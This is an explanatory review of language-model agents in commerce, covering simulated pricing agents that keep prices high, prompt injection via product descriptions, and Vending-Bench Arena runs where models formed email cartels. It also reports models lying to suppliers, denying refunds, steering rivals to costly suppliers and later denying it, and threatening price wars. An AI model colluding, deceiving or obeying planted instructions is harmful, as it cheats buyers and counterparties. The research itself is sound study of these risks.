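# Collusion, manipulation and bias among language-model agents in commerce

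## Language-model agents in commerce and the three ways they fail

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses a series of actions and carries them out through other software. In commerce, they set prices, bargain with suppliers and buy goods for consumers. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, and the person or agent on the other side of the trade is its counterparty. Economists and computer scientists have begun to test how these agents behave when rivals, sellers or incentives encourage them to act wrongly. The failures they report are mostly collusion, manipulation and bias.

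An agent works in a loop. It starts from a prompt (a written statement of its task) and a list of tools, such as a product search, a payment request or a function that changes a price. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. Anthropic's *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, written for engineers who build on Claude, describes much the same design, in which Claude runs in a loop with tools, tests and a set of "skills". The principal's wishes and a stranger's product description both reach the model as text, and nothing in the loop itself guarantees that the model will treat only the principal's text as instructions.

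*SoK*, a review of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), sorts agents into four levels by how much they may do alone. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3, people set only the goals and general constraints. The review calls an agent "autonomous" only if it doesn't need approval for each transaction, which excludes several of the best-known products of 2026.

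### What firms and shoppers delegate

A pricing agent sets a seller's prices. Anthropic's *Commerce agent*, a documentation page, describes a merchant agent that can propose a new price, a promotion or a stock order but cannot put any of them into effect. Each proposal becomes a staged change, which the operator sees as a preview card. The software checks the change against limits, including a maximum price move, both when the agent stages it and when it goes through. A person must approve it outside the conversation, for instance with a button in the merchant portal, and approval typed into the chat does not count. The page is a blueprint with example shops on fictional data, so it shows a cautious design rather than what sellers actually do. There is less evidence of live use for pricing than for the other two roles. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) argue in *How language model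 agents reshape price competition* that the subject matters in practice, but they cite proposals and vendors' blueprints rather than a count of sellers.

Agents have gone further in supplier negotiation. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, described how customers usually come to rely on them in a podcast interview, which 鲍 summarises in the Chinese-language article *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first the agent drafts each round of a negotiation and a person confirms it, on deals of $10,000 or $20,000. As trust grows, customers let the agent negotiate alone on purchases worth thousands of dollars, then tens and hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil sees almost no risk in small purchases, because large companies never used to negotiate bills below $50,000, so even a mediocre negotiator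 is an improvement. That is true only if suppliers cannot talk the agent into terms worse than the original bill.

Vertice (2026), a vendor of purchasing software, launched an agent called Ana in September that negotiates software contracts either from end to end or with a person reviewing each round. The company sets no ceiling on contract value. It claims more than 4,000 negotiations covering $500 million of spending, or about $125,000 each, with average savings of 18%. These figures come from a press release that gives no estimate of what a human buyer would have saved on the same contracts.

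A shopping agent searches, compares and buys for a consumer, who usually still has to approve the purchase. On November 13, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for ChatGPT's agents to pay without access to the user's card details, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle purchases entirely on their own, within limits on spending, category or time period.

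Walmart's design already includes that second step. In October, the retailer announced that each agent would get its own profile inside a customer's account (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*). The customer either approves every purchase or sets a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart did not say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. If it applies per order, a $100 limit does not cap what an agent can spend in a day.

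It is hard to say how much money moves this way. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast, which it credits to the research firm eMarketer, that agents will complete $1.44 billion in US online retail sales this year. The same forecast gives $1.76 billion for 2028 and $2.17 trillion for 2030. The figures would grow by about 11% a year if they all shared one unit, so "trillion" is probably a misprint for "billion". Because the unit is in doubt, the forecast deserves little weight.

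Surveys give a rough idea of how willing consumers are to let agents buy for them. Digiday cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. PYMNTS's *Holiday Retail’s AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy* reports that 24% would let an agent shop and buy for them. Agent traffic is rising from a low base. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, which sells verification of shopping agents and so has an interest in the matter, said agent traffic had increased a hundredfold over 45 days.

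Many sellers do not want shopping agents as customers, at least for now. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* lists Walmart and Sephora among the retailers that admit selected agents, and eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's among those that restrict or block some of what agents do. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and is suing the start-up Perplexity over another agent.

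### Collusion, manipulation and bias

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner watches the other's sign, and neither cuts the price because each expects the other to follow within the hour. Economists call this collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices above the level that competition would produce. The collusion is tacit if the owners only watch each other's signs, and explicit if they talk and agree on a price, or agree that one will serve lorries and the other cars.

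Manipulation is a counterparty's attempt to change an agent's choice by false claims, pressure or planted instructions. A seller can lie to a shopping agent that another buyer is on the way, just as a used-car dealer might lie to a person. A seller can also try prompt injection, which would hardly work on a person. This means placing text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent will obey it as an instruction. For example, the seller might add to a product description an instruction for any agent reading it to buy that item and ignore the rest.

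Bias can occur without anyone lying. It is a systematic tilt in an agent's choices that the stated wishes of its principal, the person it acts for, do not justify. Suppose someone sends a friend out for the cheapest decent olive oil, and the friend takes the bottle at eye level. Doing so once would be a slip, but doing so every time is bias. A single transaction can seldom reveal the tilt, because it is a pattern across many choices. The same choice may also be biased for one principal and correct for another who asked for that brand.

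A purchase can involve both bias and manipulation when a seller learns of an agent's bias and arranges its listing to profit from it. If the listing only exploits the bias, without a false claim, pressure or planted instruction, it is still a case of bias. A practical way to tell the two apart is to remove the seller's misleading text. If the agent still makes the same bad choice, it was already biased.

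The three failures harm different parties, and the incentive to fix them differs too. Collusion harms buyers but raises the earnings of the colluding agents' principals, so a seller whose pricing agent has drifted into setting high prices has no commercial reason to complain and may not even check. Manipulation harms the agent's own principal, who pays too much or gets the wrong thing and would gladly pay for a better agent. Bias can harm the principal, who misses the better offer, or an honest seller who made that offer, lost the sale and may never find out why. Depending on the contract, someone else may bear some of the principal's loss. NDTV Profit reports that Best Buy's terms hold customers responsible for what their agents do, whereas American Express has introduced protection against some charges that result from agents' errors.

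### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Judging whether a price is too high requires a benchmark. The competitive price is the price at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price. Game theorists call this the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, where the market opens only once. The monopoly price is the price a single owner of all the sellers would set to maximise their joint profit.

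A small invented example shows both. Two cafés sell slightly different coffee, and each cup costs $2 to make. A café's daily sales are 80 cups, minus 20 for every dollar of its own price, plus 10 for every dollar of its rival's. If both charge $4, each sells 40 cups and earns $80. Neither can do better alone, since a café that went up to $5 would earn $60 and one that went down to $3 would also earn $60. So $4 is the competitive price. If both charge $5, each sells 30 cups and earns $90, the most they can earn together, and $5 is the monopoly price. (Had the coffees been identical, with every customer going to the cheaper café, the competitive price would have fallen to about the $2 that a cup costs.)

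At $5, each café is tempted to cheat, because one that drops to $4 while its rival stays at $5 sells 50 cups and earns $100. If the cafés opened for only one day, both would see this and the high price would not last. But they open every day. Suppose each responds to an undercut by charging $4 from then on. Compared with staying at $5, a café that cheats gains $10 on the first day and loses $10 every day after. If tomorrow's profit counts for at least a little more than half as much as today's, cheating is unprofitable, so the cafés can keep prices high without communicating.

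Bichler and colleagues stress that the theory of repeated games shows which outcomes sellers can sustain, from near the competitive price to near the monopoly price, but does not predict which one a particular way of setting prices will reach. Researchers have to run the agents to find out. They often report the result on a scale called the collusion index, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

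### Why the law separates tacit from explicit collusion

The two kinds of collusion can cost buyers the same amount even though one is illegal and the other is generally legal. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Both laws require some agreement or contact between firms. A seller who reads a rival's posted price and decides alone not to undercut it generally breaks neither law. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" for the high prices they study because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

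Agents make the line harder to draw. Two firms may each give an agent an innocent instruction to raise profit, and the agents may then agree on a price in messages that neither firm reads. No employee made this written agreement, and whether it counts as an agreement between the firms is much less clear than with the telephone call.

Explicit and tacit collusion also differ in how they can be detected. Language-model agents that collude explicitly do so in ordinary language, so an investigator can read their messages if someone has kept the logs. Tacit collusion leaves only prices, and high prices can have innocent causes such as more expensive supplies or strong demand. To show that a price is above the competitive level, an authority must first estimate costs and demand, which firms know imperfectly and seldom publish. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the demand formula and can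 calculate both benchmark prices exactly. This is a large part of why the evidence on tacit collusion by agents comes from simulations. It is also a reason to be careful about applying the results to real markets, where nobody has the formula.

### Instructions, structural safeguards and identity verification

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not coordinate with competitors", "do not pay more than $100" or "ignore instructions in product pages". It works only to the extent that the model follows it, and everything else the model reads also affects its behavior.

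A structural safeguard is a rule, penalty or market design outside the model that changes what agents can do or gain. One example is the limit on price changes in Anthropic's merchant blueprint. Software checks each change regardless of what the model writes, so the limit holds even if a supplier persuades the agent that a huge increase is justified. A fine for collusion leaves agents able to collude but makes it less profitable. In its review of earlier work, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) similarly distinguishes an enforcement mechanism from a prohibition that exists only in the prompt.

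Identity verification proves which agent is acting and which principal is responsible for it. It matters most against a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent ones, for example to praise its own goods under fifty names. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a reputation system in agent marketplaces, points out that identity credentials establish who an entity is but not the quality of its service. A verified seller can still lie, although the victim will know whom to pursue.

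Real systems mix these remedies. Walmart's profile identifies the agent, and the profile's spending limit is a structural safeguard. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports that the first live agent marketplaces combine tests of the agents with market rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. Testing an agent before it trades is useful, but because collusion takes at least two agents, testing one alone is unlikely to reveal it.

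### What robustness would mean

A pricing agent is robust to collusion if its prices stay close to the competitive price when it meets other agents over many rounds, including copies of itself. The measure is the gap between its price and the competitive price once prices have settled. Where agents can write to each other, a second measure is the share of runs in which they agree on prices or divide the market. Both measures are necessary because agents can agree on a price and then undercut each other, or keep prices high without discussing them.

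To test for manipulation, an experimenter runs the same purchase many times with a seller's false claim or planted instruction and many times without it, then compares how often the agent picks that seller. A robust agent picks the seller equally often in both conditions, and its principal pays the same amount. The claims tested must be false or irrelevant, because a true statement that a hotel has closed should change the agent's choice. An agent that ignored everything a counterparty wrote would be impossible to manipulate, but it would also miss relevant information of this kind.

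To measure bias, researchers change a feature that is irrelevant to what the principal wants, such as the order of a list, while holding price and quality fixed. The size of the bias is the change, in percentage points, in how often the agent chooses the same product. A robust agent shows no change beyond chance. Harm to the principal must be measured separately, because a strong bias between two nearly identical products hardly harms the buyer but may ruin one of the sellers.

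An agent can score well on all of these measures while doing its job badly. A shopping agent that never buys anything resists every manipulation, and a pricing agent that sells below cost will never look collusive. A robustness score therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports how well the agent did the job its principal gave it.

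## Pricing agents that keep prices high without communicating

Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that two Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error what each price earns, can settle on prices well above the competitive level in a simulated market without exchanging a message. However, it was doubtful that real sellers would use Q-learning, because it needs a long and costly training period and rivals can exploit it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the same market. The models needed no extra training, and their prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred periods.

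### The game

A run has two sellers and lasts 300 periods. In each period both agents set a price at the same moment, and a formula then determines how much each seller sells. In the standard version, seller 1's sales are

q₁ = 100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1)

where A₁ = e^((2 − p₁) / 0.25) and A₂ = e^((2 − p₂) / 0.25).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices in dollars. A₁ measures how attractive seller 1's product is to customers, and it falls as p₁ rises. The 2 represents the product's quality, and the 0.25 represents how different the two products seem to customers. If the 0.25 were smaller, more customers would switch sellers to save a cent. The 1 in the first formula is the attractiveness of buying nothing. Each unit costs $1 to make, so seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

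*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), which reruns the game with another model, gives a competitive price of $1.473 and a monopoly price of $1.925. Each seller earns $22.29 a period at the competitive price and $33.75 at the monopoly price. Sellers at the monopoly price have a strong incentive to undercut each other. By the formula, a seller that drops alone from $1.925 to $1.66 earns about $41 in that period, while its rival earns about $20.

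The collusion index places any price between the two benchmarks:

collusion index = (price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

A price of $1.70 gives an index of (1.70 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.227 / 0.452, or about 0.50. If two sellers both charge $1.70, each earns about $30.40, which includes roughly 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. This share is higher than the index because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. The index can also exceed 1, which means the sellers charge more than a monopolist would and earn less than they would at the monopoly price.

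Neither agent receives the demand formula. Each reads its cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of up to 100 past periods with its own price, sales and profit and its rival's price. Neither agent is told that its rival is a program, and the two cannot write to each other. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent writes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, and reads them in the next period. In a test with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs with its files and in 6 of 12 when the researchers wiped them after every period.

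The researchers compared two wordings of the prompt. Both make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore different strategies. The first, called here the profitability prompt, adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, invites risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions coordination, retaliation or price wars.

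### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The original results come from an older model, GPT-4, tested in December 2023 and January 2024 with 21 runs for each prompt. Fish and colleagues chose it because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged $1.689, an index of 0.48. The profitability prompt led to clearly higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

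The researchers asked fresh agents with each prompt whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, and all 20 answers for each prompt were yes. The undercutting prompt therefore changed how agents used this fact, rather than supplying it.

In February 2026 the team repeated the game with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using only the profitability prompt. Prices averaged $1.79, with a median of $1.72. The paper describes this as about halfway to the monopoly price, which fits the median (an index of 0.55) better than the mean (0.70). Average profit was $27.19, only 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Two sellers that both held $1.79 throughout would earn about $32.50 each, so in some runs or periods the two prices must have been far apart or much too high. The newer model still overcharges buyers, but it earns less from high prices than a steady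 cartel would.

Results differ more with other models. Garra used the same prompts and files with DeepSeek-V3.1, again running each prompt 21 times. The profitability prompt still led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The study therefore did not reproduce half of the original result, although its main purpose was to test fines and other remedies in this game.

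### Why an agent does not undercut

The two cafés in the earlier example could keep their prices high because each expected that if it undercut the other, the other would lower its price too. Economists call this reward and punishment. It works without communication because each seller only needs to anticipate how its rival will react.

The agents' plans contain such expectations. Fish and colleagues split the plans from the GPT-4 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mention a price war. A program that compares the meanings of sentences classed 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profitability prompt. This link between the prompt and the sentences is only a correlation, in a tiny part of the text. A model may also write a reason that has nothing to do with the price it then sets.

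To test whether thinking about price wars leads agents to set higher prices, the researchers reset each finished run to an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th, and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another plan. They also erased its insights file, in case it conflicted with the new sentence. Over 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price was on average $0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect was larger with the undercutting prompt ($0.058) than with the profitability prompt ($0.020), as one would expect if agents with the profitability prompt were already inclined to avoid a price war.

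Erasing the insights is unlikely to have raised prices by itself, because in a second set of trials the researchers erased the same file but planted sentences about undercutting instead, and prices fell by $0.038. The content of the plan therefore changes the price. The trials don't show how much of the whole gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price comes from concern about price wars, since the researchers measured only one price in each trial, early in a run.

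The prices show some punishment, though not much. In runs with the profitability prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next. With the undercutting prompt, the reaction was about a fifth as large. If these averages held for large cuts, a seller that dropped its price from $1.925 to $1.66 and kept it there would eventually bring its rival's price down by only about 5 cents. It would still earn around $39 a period, compared with $33.75 at the higher price. The agents may react more sharply to a large cut than to the small movements that make up most of the data. But punishment was also weak when an agent with the undercutting prompt faced one with the profitability prompt. The undercutting agent charged less and earned more, and its rival lowered its prices, but not enough to remove that advantage.

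The expectation of a price war seems to do more to keep prices high than any price war the agents actually wage. This differs from a textbook cartel, whose members really would start a price war if one of them undercut the others. It also means that a rival willing to undercut these agents could do well against them.

### Impatience, missing data and more sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. They used the same demand formula and costs with a smaller open model, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods. They gave each agent a discount factor in its prompt, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this period's. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents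 had 0.

Theory gives a clear reason why this number should matter. Let C be a seller's profit per period while both keep the price high, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit once both have gone back to the competitive price. If any cut brings the competitive price back for good, the high price lasts only when both sellers have a discount factor of at least

(D − C) / (D − N).

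The two cafés in the earlier example each earn $90 at the high price, $100 from a day's cheating and $80 under competition, so the threshold is (100 − 90) / (100 − 80), or 0.5. An impatient seller with a factor of 0 never meets it, even with a patient partner, because it gives no weight to the profit it would lose tomorrow.

Data matter because a punishment must follow a detected cut. If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

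(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

In the café example, the patience a seller needs to keep its price high rises from 0.5 when its rival notices every cut to 0.67 when the rival notices half of them and 0.91 when it notices one in ten. To make price cuts harder to notice, Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents, which still saw its own sales and profits.

The table gives the paper's main results. The third column is the paper's own measure, the percentage by which the average price exceeds $1.47. The last column converts the prices to the collusion index, using the competitive and monopoly prices that the demand formula implies for each number of sellers.

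| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Large and small model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| One patient agent, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Two patient agents, one without the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program, still learning | $1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
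| Patient agent and a Q-learning program, frozen | $1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 0.42 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | 0.26 |

The patience and data results go in the direction the theory predicts, but prices fall only part of the way to the competitive level. In the paper's simple model, where a seller can choose only the high price or the competitive one, a single impatient seller ends collusion. Real prices can lie in between. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. Under the demand formula, the price that maximizes immediate profit against a rival charging $1.65 is about $1.55, which is already above the competitive price. Charging $1.60 instead reduces that profit by less than 1%. An impatient seller can therefore charge high prices without considering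 the future, if its rival does so first.

In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and stayed there, whatever the other agent did. The other agent, which could see both prices, first tried higher prices, got no response, and ended at $1.55, just below its rival's price. This fits the idea that a seller cannot respond to a signal it does not see.

Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, so buyers evidently get little protection when one seller runs a weaker model. Prices took 458 periods to settle between a 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 195 between two large agents, but they ended at almost the same level. In the run that the paper describes, the large model held a steady price while the small one tried different prices and gradually came to follow it. The large model then lowered its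 price to $1.75, while the small one charged $1.80.

The paper compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 with three and $1.31 with five. Five agents charging $1.51 are 3% above the two-seller figure and about 15% above the competitive price for five. Three agents charged $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three, so adding a third seller did not help buyers. Prices with five sellers were still further above the competitive level than prices in a pair with one impatient seller. The $1.51 is the lowest of the five agents' prices in the last period, averaged over the runs, so the typical price was probably higher.

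The paper's test for "sustained collusion" is also confusing because it ignores how high prices are. It counts prices as settled when they stay within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Two impatient agents at the competitive price pass, but an agent facing a Q-learning program that keeps learning never does, even though prices in that market end 8% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds of program disrupts coordination entirely. Prices in the mixed market did fail to settle, but buyers there paid slightly more than in the market with unequal data, where prices settled.

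In a check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, two patient agents with the same data again charged more than pairs that differed in patience or data, but all three kinds of pair charged much more than with DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, a patient and an impatient agent 36%, and a pair with unequal data 42%. The monopoly price is only 31% above the competitive one, so even the mismatched pairs charged more than a monopolist would. At the patient pair's average price of $2.31, each seller would earn about $24 a period, barely more than under competition, while customers would buy fewer than 40 units in total instead of 94. Two impatient agents priced at about $1.05, just above cost and too low to maximise even immediate profit. The agents responded to the wording about patience but did not calculate the prices that the theory predicts.

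Fish and colleagues also tested impatience, with a milder instruction that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. When they added it to the undercutting prompt, the average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685, although the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. This result conflicts less with those of Keppo and colleagues than it seems to. If any cut from the monopoly price in this market brought competition back for good, even the most profitable cut would not be worthwhile for a seller who valued the next period's profit at 0.4 or more of this period's. A seller with a mild preference for early profit is far above that threshold, while one who gives future profit no weight is far below it. Few firms that change prices daily would value tomorrow's profit at less than half of today's, so the gap in patience that lowered prices in Keppo and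 colleagues' experiment may be rare among real sellers.

### What the agent reads

The two studies described so far changed the agents' goals, rivals and data. Bichler and colleagues changed how the software presents the market to the model and turns the model's answer into a price. They did much of this in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost.

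One type of agent, like those of Fish and colleagues, reads the raw history of past periods, including the rival's prices, and posts a single price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even in the harsher market, and consumers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. The other type reads a summary of its own past results, without the rival's prices, and assigns a probability to each price on a fixed list. To save money, the software draws prices from this distribution for 25 or 50 periods before it queries the model again. When two agents of this type competed, prices fell quickly towards the competitive level, and consumers received 95% of the gains.

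These two designs differ in several ways, so the researchers returned to the market with differentiated products and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. Asking for a distribution instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the collusion index, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete second design, with a query every 50 periods, had an index of 0.13. Individual runs varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the reductions came from changing the information the agents received, not the form of their answers.

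The agents' notes changed along with the prices. When the agents read raw histories and saw the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival. When they read summaries and could not see the rival's prices, only 3% to 6% did. Here the notes were about which prices had recently sold well, and the agents were not reasoning about a rival, so they had no price war to avoid.

Hiding a rival's prices from an agent does not always prevent high prices, though. In a single run in the harsher market, one agent had raw histories, while the other read summaries and could not see its rival's prices. The first kept returning to a high price, the second learned from its own sales that high prices worked, and prices stayed well above the competitive level. The second agent mostly charged less than the first and took 71% of the profit in the final 100 periods as a result.

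Conventional learning programs can also keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues ran seven of them against each other for ten million periods in the harsher market. Of the 21 pairings without the program UCB ("upper confidence bound"), 20 ended at competitive prices. UCB adds a bonus to each price's average profit so far, with larger bonuses for prices it has seldom tried, and chooses the price with the highest total. Two copies of it stayed near the price ceiling, at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the ceiling (1). One plausible reason is that UCB chooses prices with little randomness, so two copies can make the same choices at the same time and each can learn what a high price earns when the other charges it too.

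UCB has no model of its rival, makes no threats and writes nothing down, so its behaviour is hard to call a conspiracy. This helps explain why the paper uses the term "price regimes" instead of "collusion", which has a legal meaning. A regime is a pattern that the programs fall into, and a seller might still profit by departing from it. Fish and colleagues do use "collusion", but broadly, for high prices that learning algorithms produce without anyone designing them to. A court looking for an agreement between such programs would find only prices and, with language models, some private notes about price wars.

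### Do "robust" and "fragile" conflict?

Fish and colleagues call their result robust because prices stayed above the competitive level when they added random shifts in demand, made one product better than the other, or paired agents with different prompts. Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile because prices fell when the sellers differed. Both claims can be true, since a drop from 22% to 10% above the competitive level helps buyers but still leaves prices too high. In the main experiment by Keppo and colleagues, the average price was above the competitive level in every condition with at least one patient agent, although only slightly so against the frozen Q-learning program.

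The word "fragile" is too strong for some of their own evidence. That description rests partly on the low figure for five sellers, which rises from 3% to about 15% with the right benchmark. The pairs of GPT-5-mini agents that differed in patience or data also still priced above the monopoly level. The effect of the number of sellers is unsettled too. In single runs in the harsher market, Bichler and colleagues saw three agents with raw histories repeatedly raise and undercut prices, while four such agents reached the price ceiling by period 74 and stayed there.

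The high prices are not robust to every change in setup. With the undercutting prompt, GPT-4 set high prices, but DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices slightly below the competitive level. Giving agents summaries instead of raw histories changed prices more than most of the changes that Fish and colleagues tried, and all their runs used raw histories. High prices are therefore a common result of one sensible way to build a pricing agent, but using a language model does not by itself produce them.

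Competition between types of agent may also bring high prices down. An agent with raw histories competed for 300 periods against a fast-learning conventional program that could see its prices. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods and earned only 29% of the profit. Agents that read summaries earned 71% to 72% of the profit against four slower-learning programs, mostly by undercutting them. A seller might well prefer an agent that cuts prices, at least while its rivals' programs are slow to respond.

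None of these markets had changing costs or shoppers who had to search for the lowest price, and none of the researchers observed real sellers. It is hard to say in which direction these omissions bias the results. The conditions under which prices stayed highest are easy to imagine outside the laboratory. Competing shops that subscribe to the same pricing service may end up with the same model, prompt and feed of each other's prices, even if none of them chose to be alike.

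## Simulated vending businesses that agree on prices

The pricing agents described so far could not write to each other, so they could coordinate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, competing agents can also email each other. Several models have used email to collude explicitly, proposing minimum prices or a division of products among the sellers.

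### How the Arena works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent test that the Arena builds on. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates and orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

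Some suppliers quote the agent unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent to maximise its profit and bank balance, and says it will judge the agent "solely" on its balance at the end of the year. A refund therefore counts against the agent unless it brings in later sales.

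In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the market resembles the harsher market in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, where the competitive price was close to cost.

Inc. Russia reports that in the July round the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems, but they saw human names and could not tell which model was behind each one. They could also complain to a management address. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every complaint received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Management never intervened, so only the agents themselves could break up a cartel or keep it going.

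### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) to charge the same prices, which were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. "My pricing coordination worked!" the agent wrote. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock. A rival that overpaid for its goods while keeping to the agreed prices would have earned a smaller margin.

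OpenAI's GPT-5.5 apparently did well without such methods. In April, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the model had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon Labs later reported that GPT-5.5 cited real prices to suppliers, and that it never accepted an invitation to collude in the June round.

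Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it fixed prices less often than its predecessors and did none of the other things that had worried the company, such as lying about refunds or using its stock to dictate a competitor's prices. When it did collude, it did so quite openly. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it and decided that no rule forbade "tacit price coordination". It then agreed to the proposal by email, which made the coordination explicit rather than tacit, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

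Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened price wars against agents that strayed from the agreed prices. In one message, it warned a rival that it and a partner had much deeper reserves and asked the rival to raise its prices again. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments planned with price wars in mind but barely reacted to a price cut. An agent with email can threaten a price war before spending any money on one.

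Some of Opus 4.8's high prices did not come from collusion. In the Arena, it charged well above its competitors for a Coke and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped. It wrote about "premium positioning" in its reasoning, but someone who saw only the price might have suspected a cartel. The model was also bad at business in other ways, and wired about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had.

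Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations. Five runs is a very small sample, but Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in its internal business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even this gap could be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten if both models were equally likely to form a cartel.

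Fable 5 wrote roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which would give it more chances to collude. The number of emails doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share of Fable 5's emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

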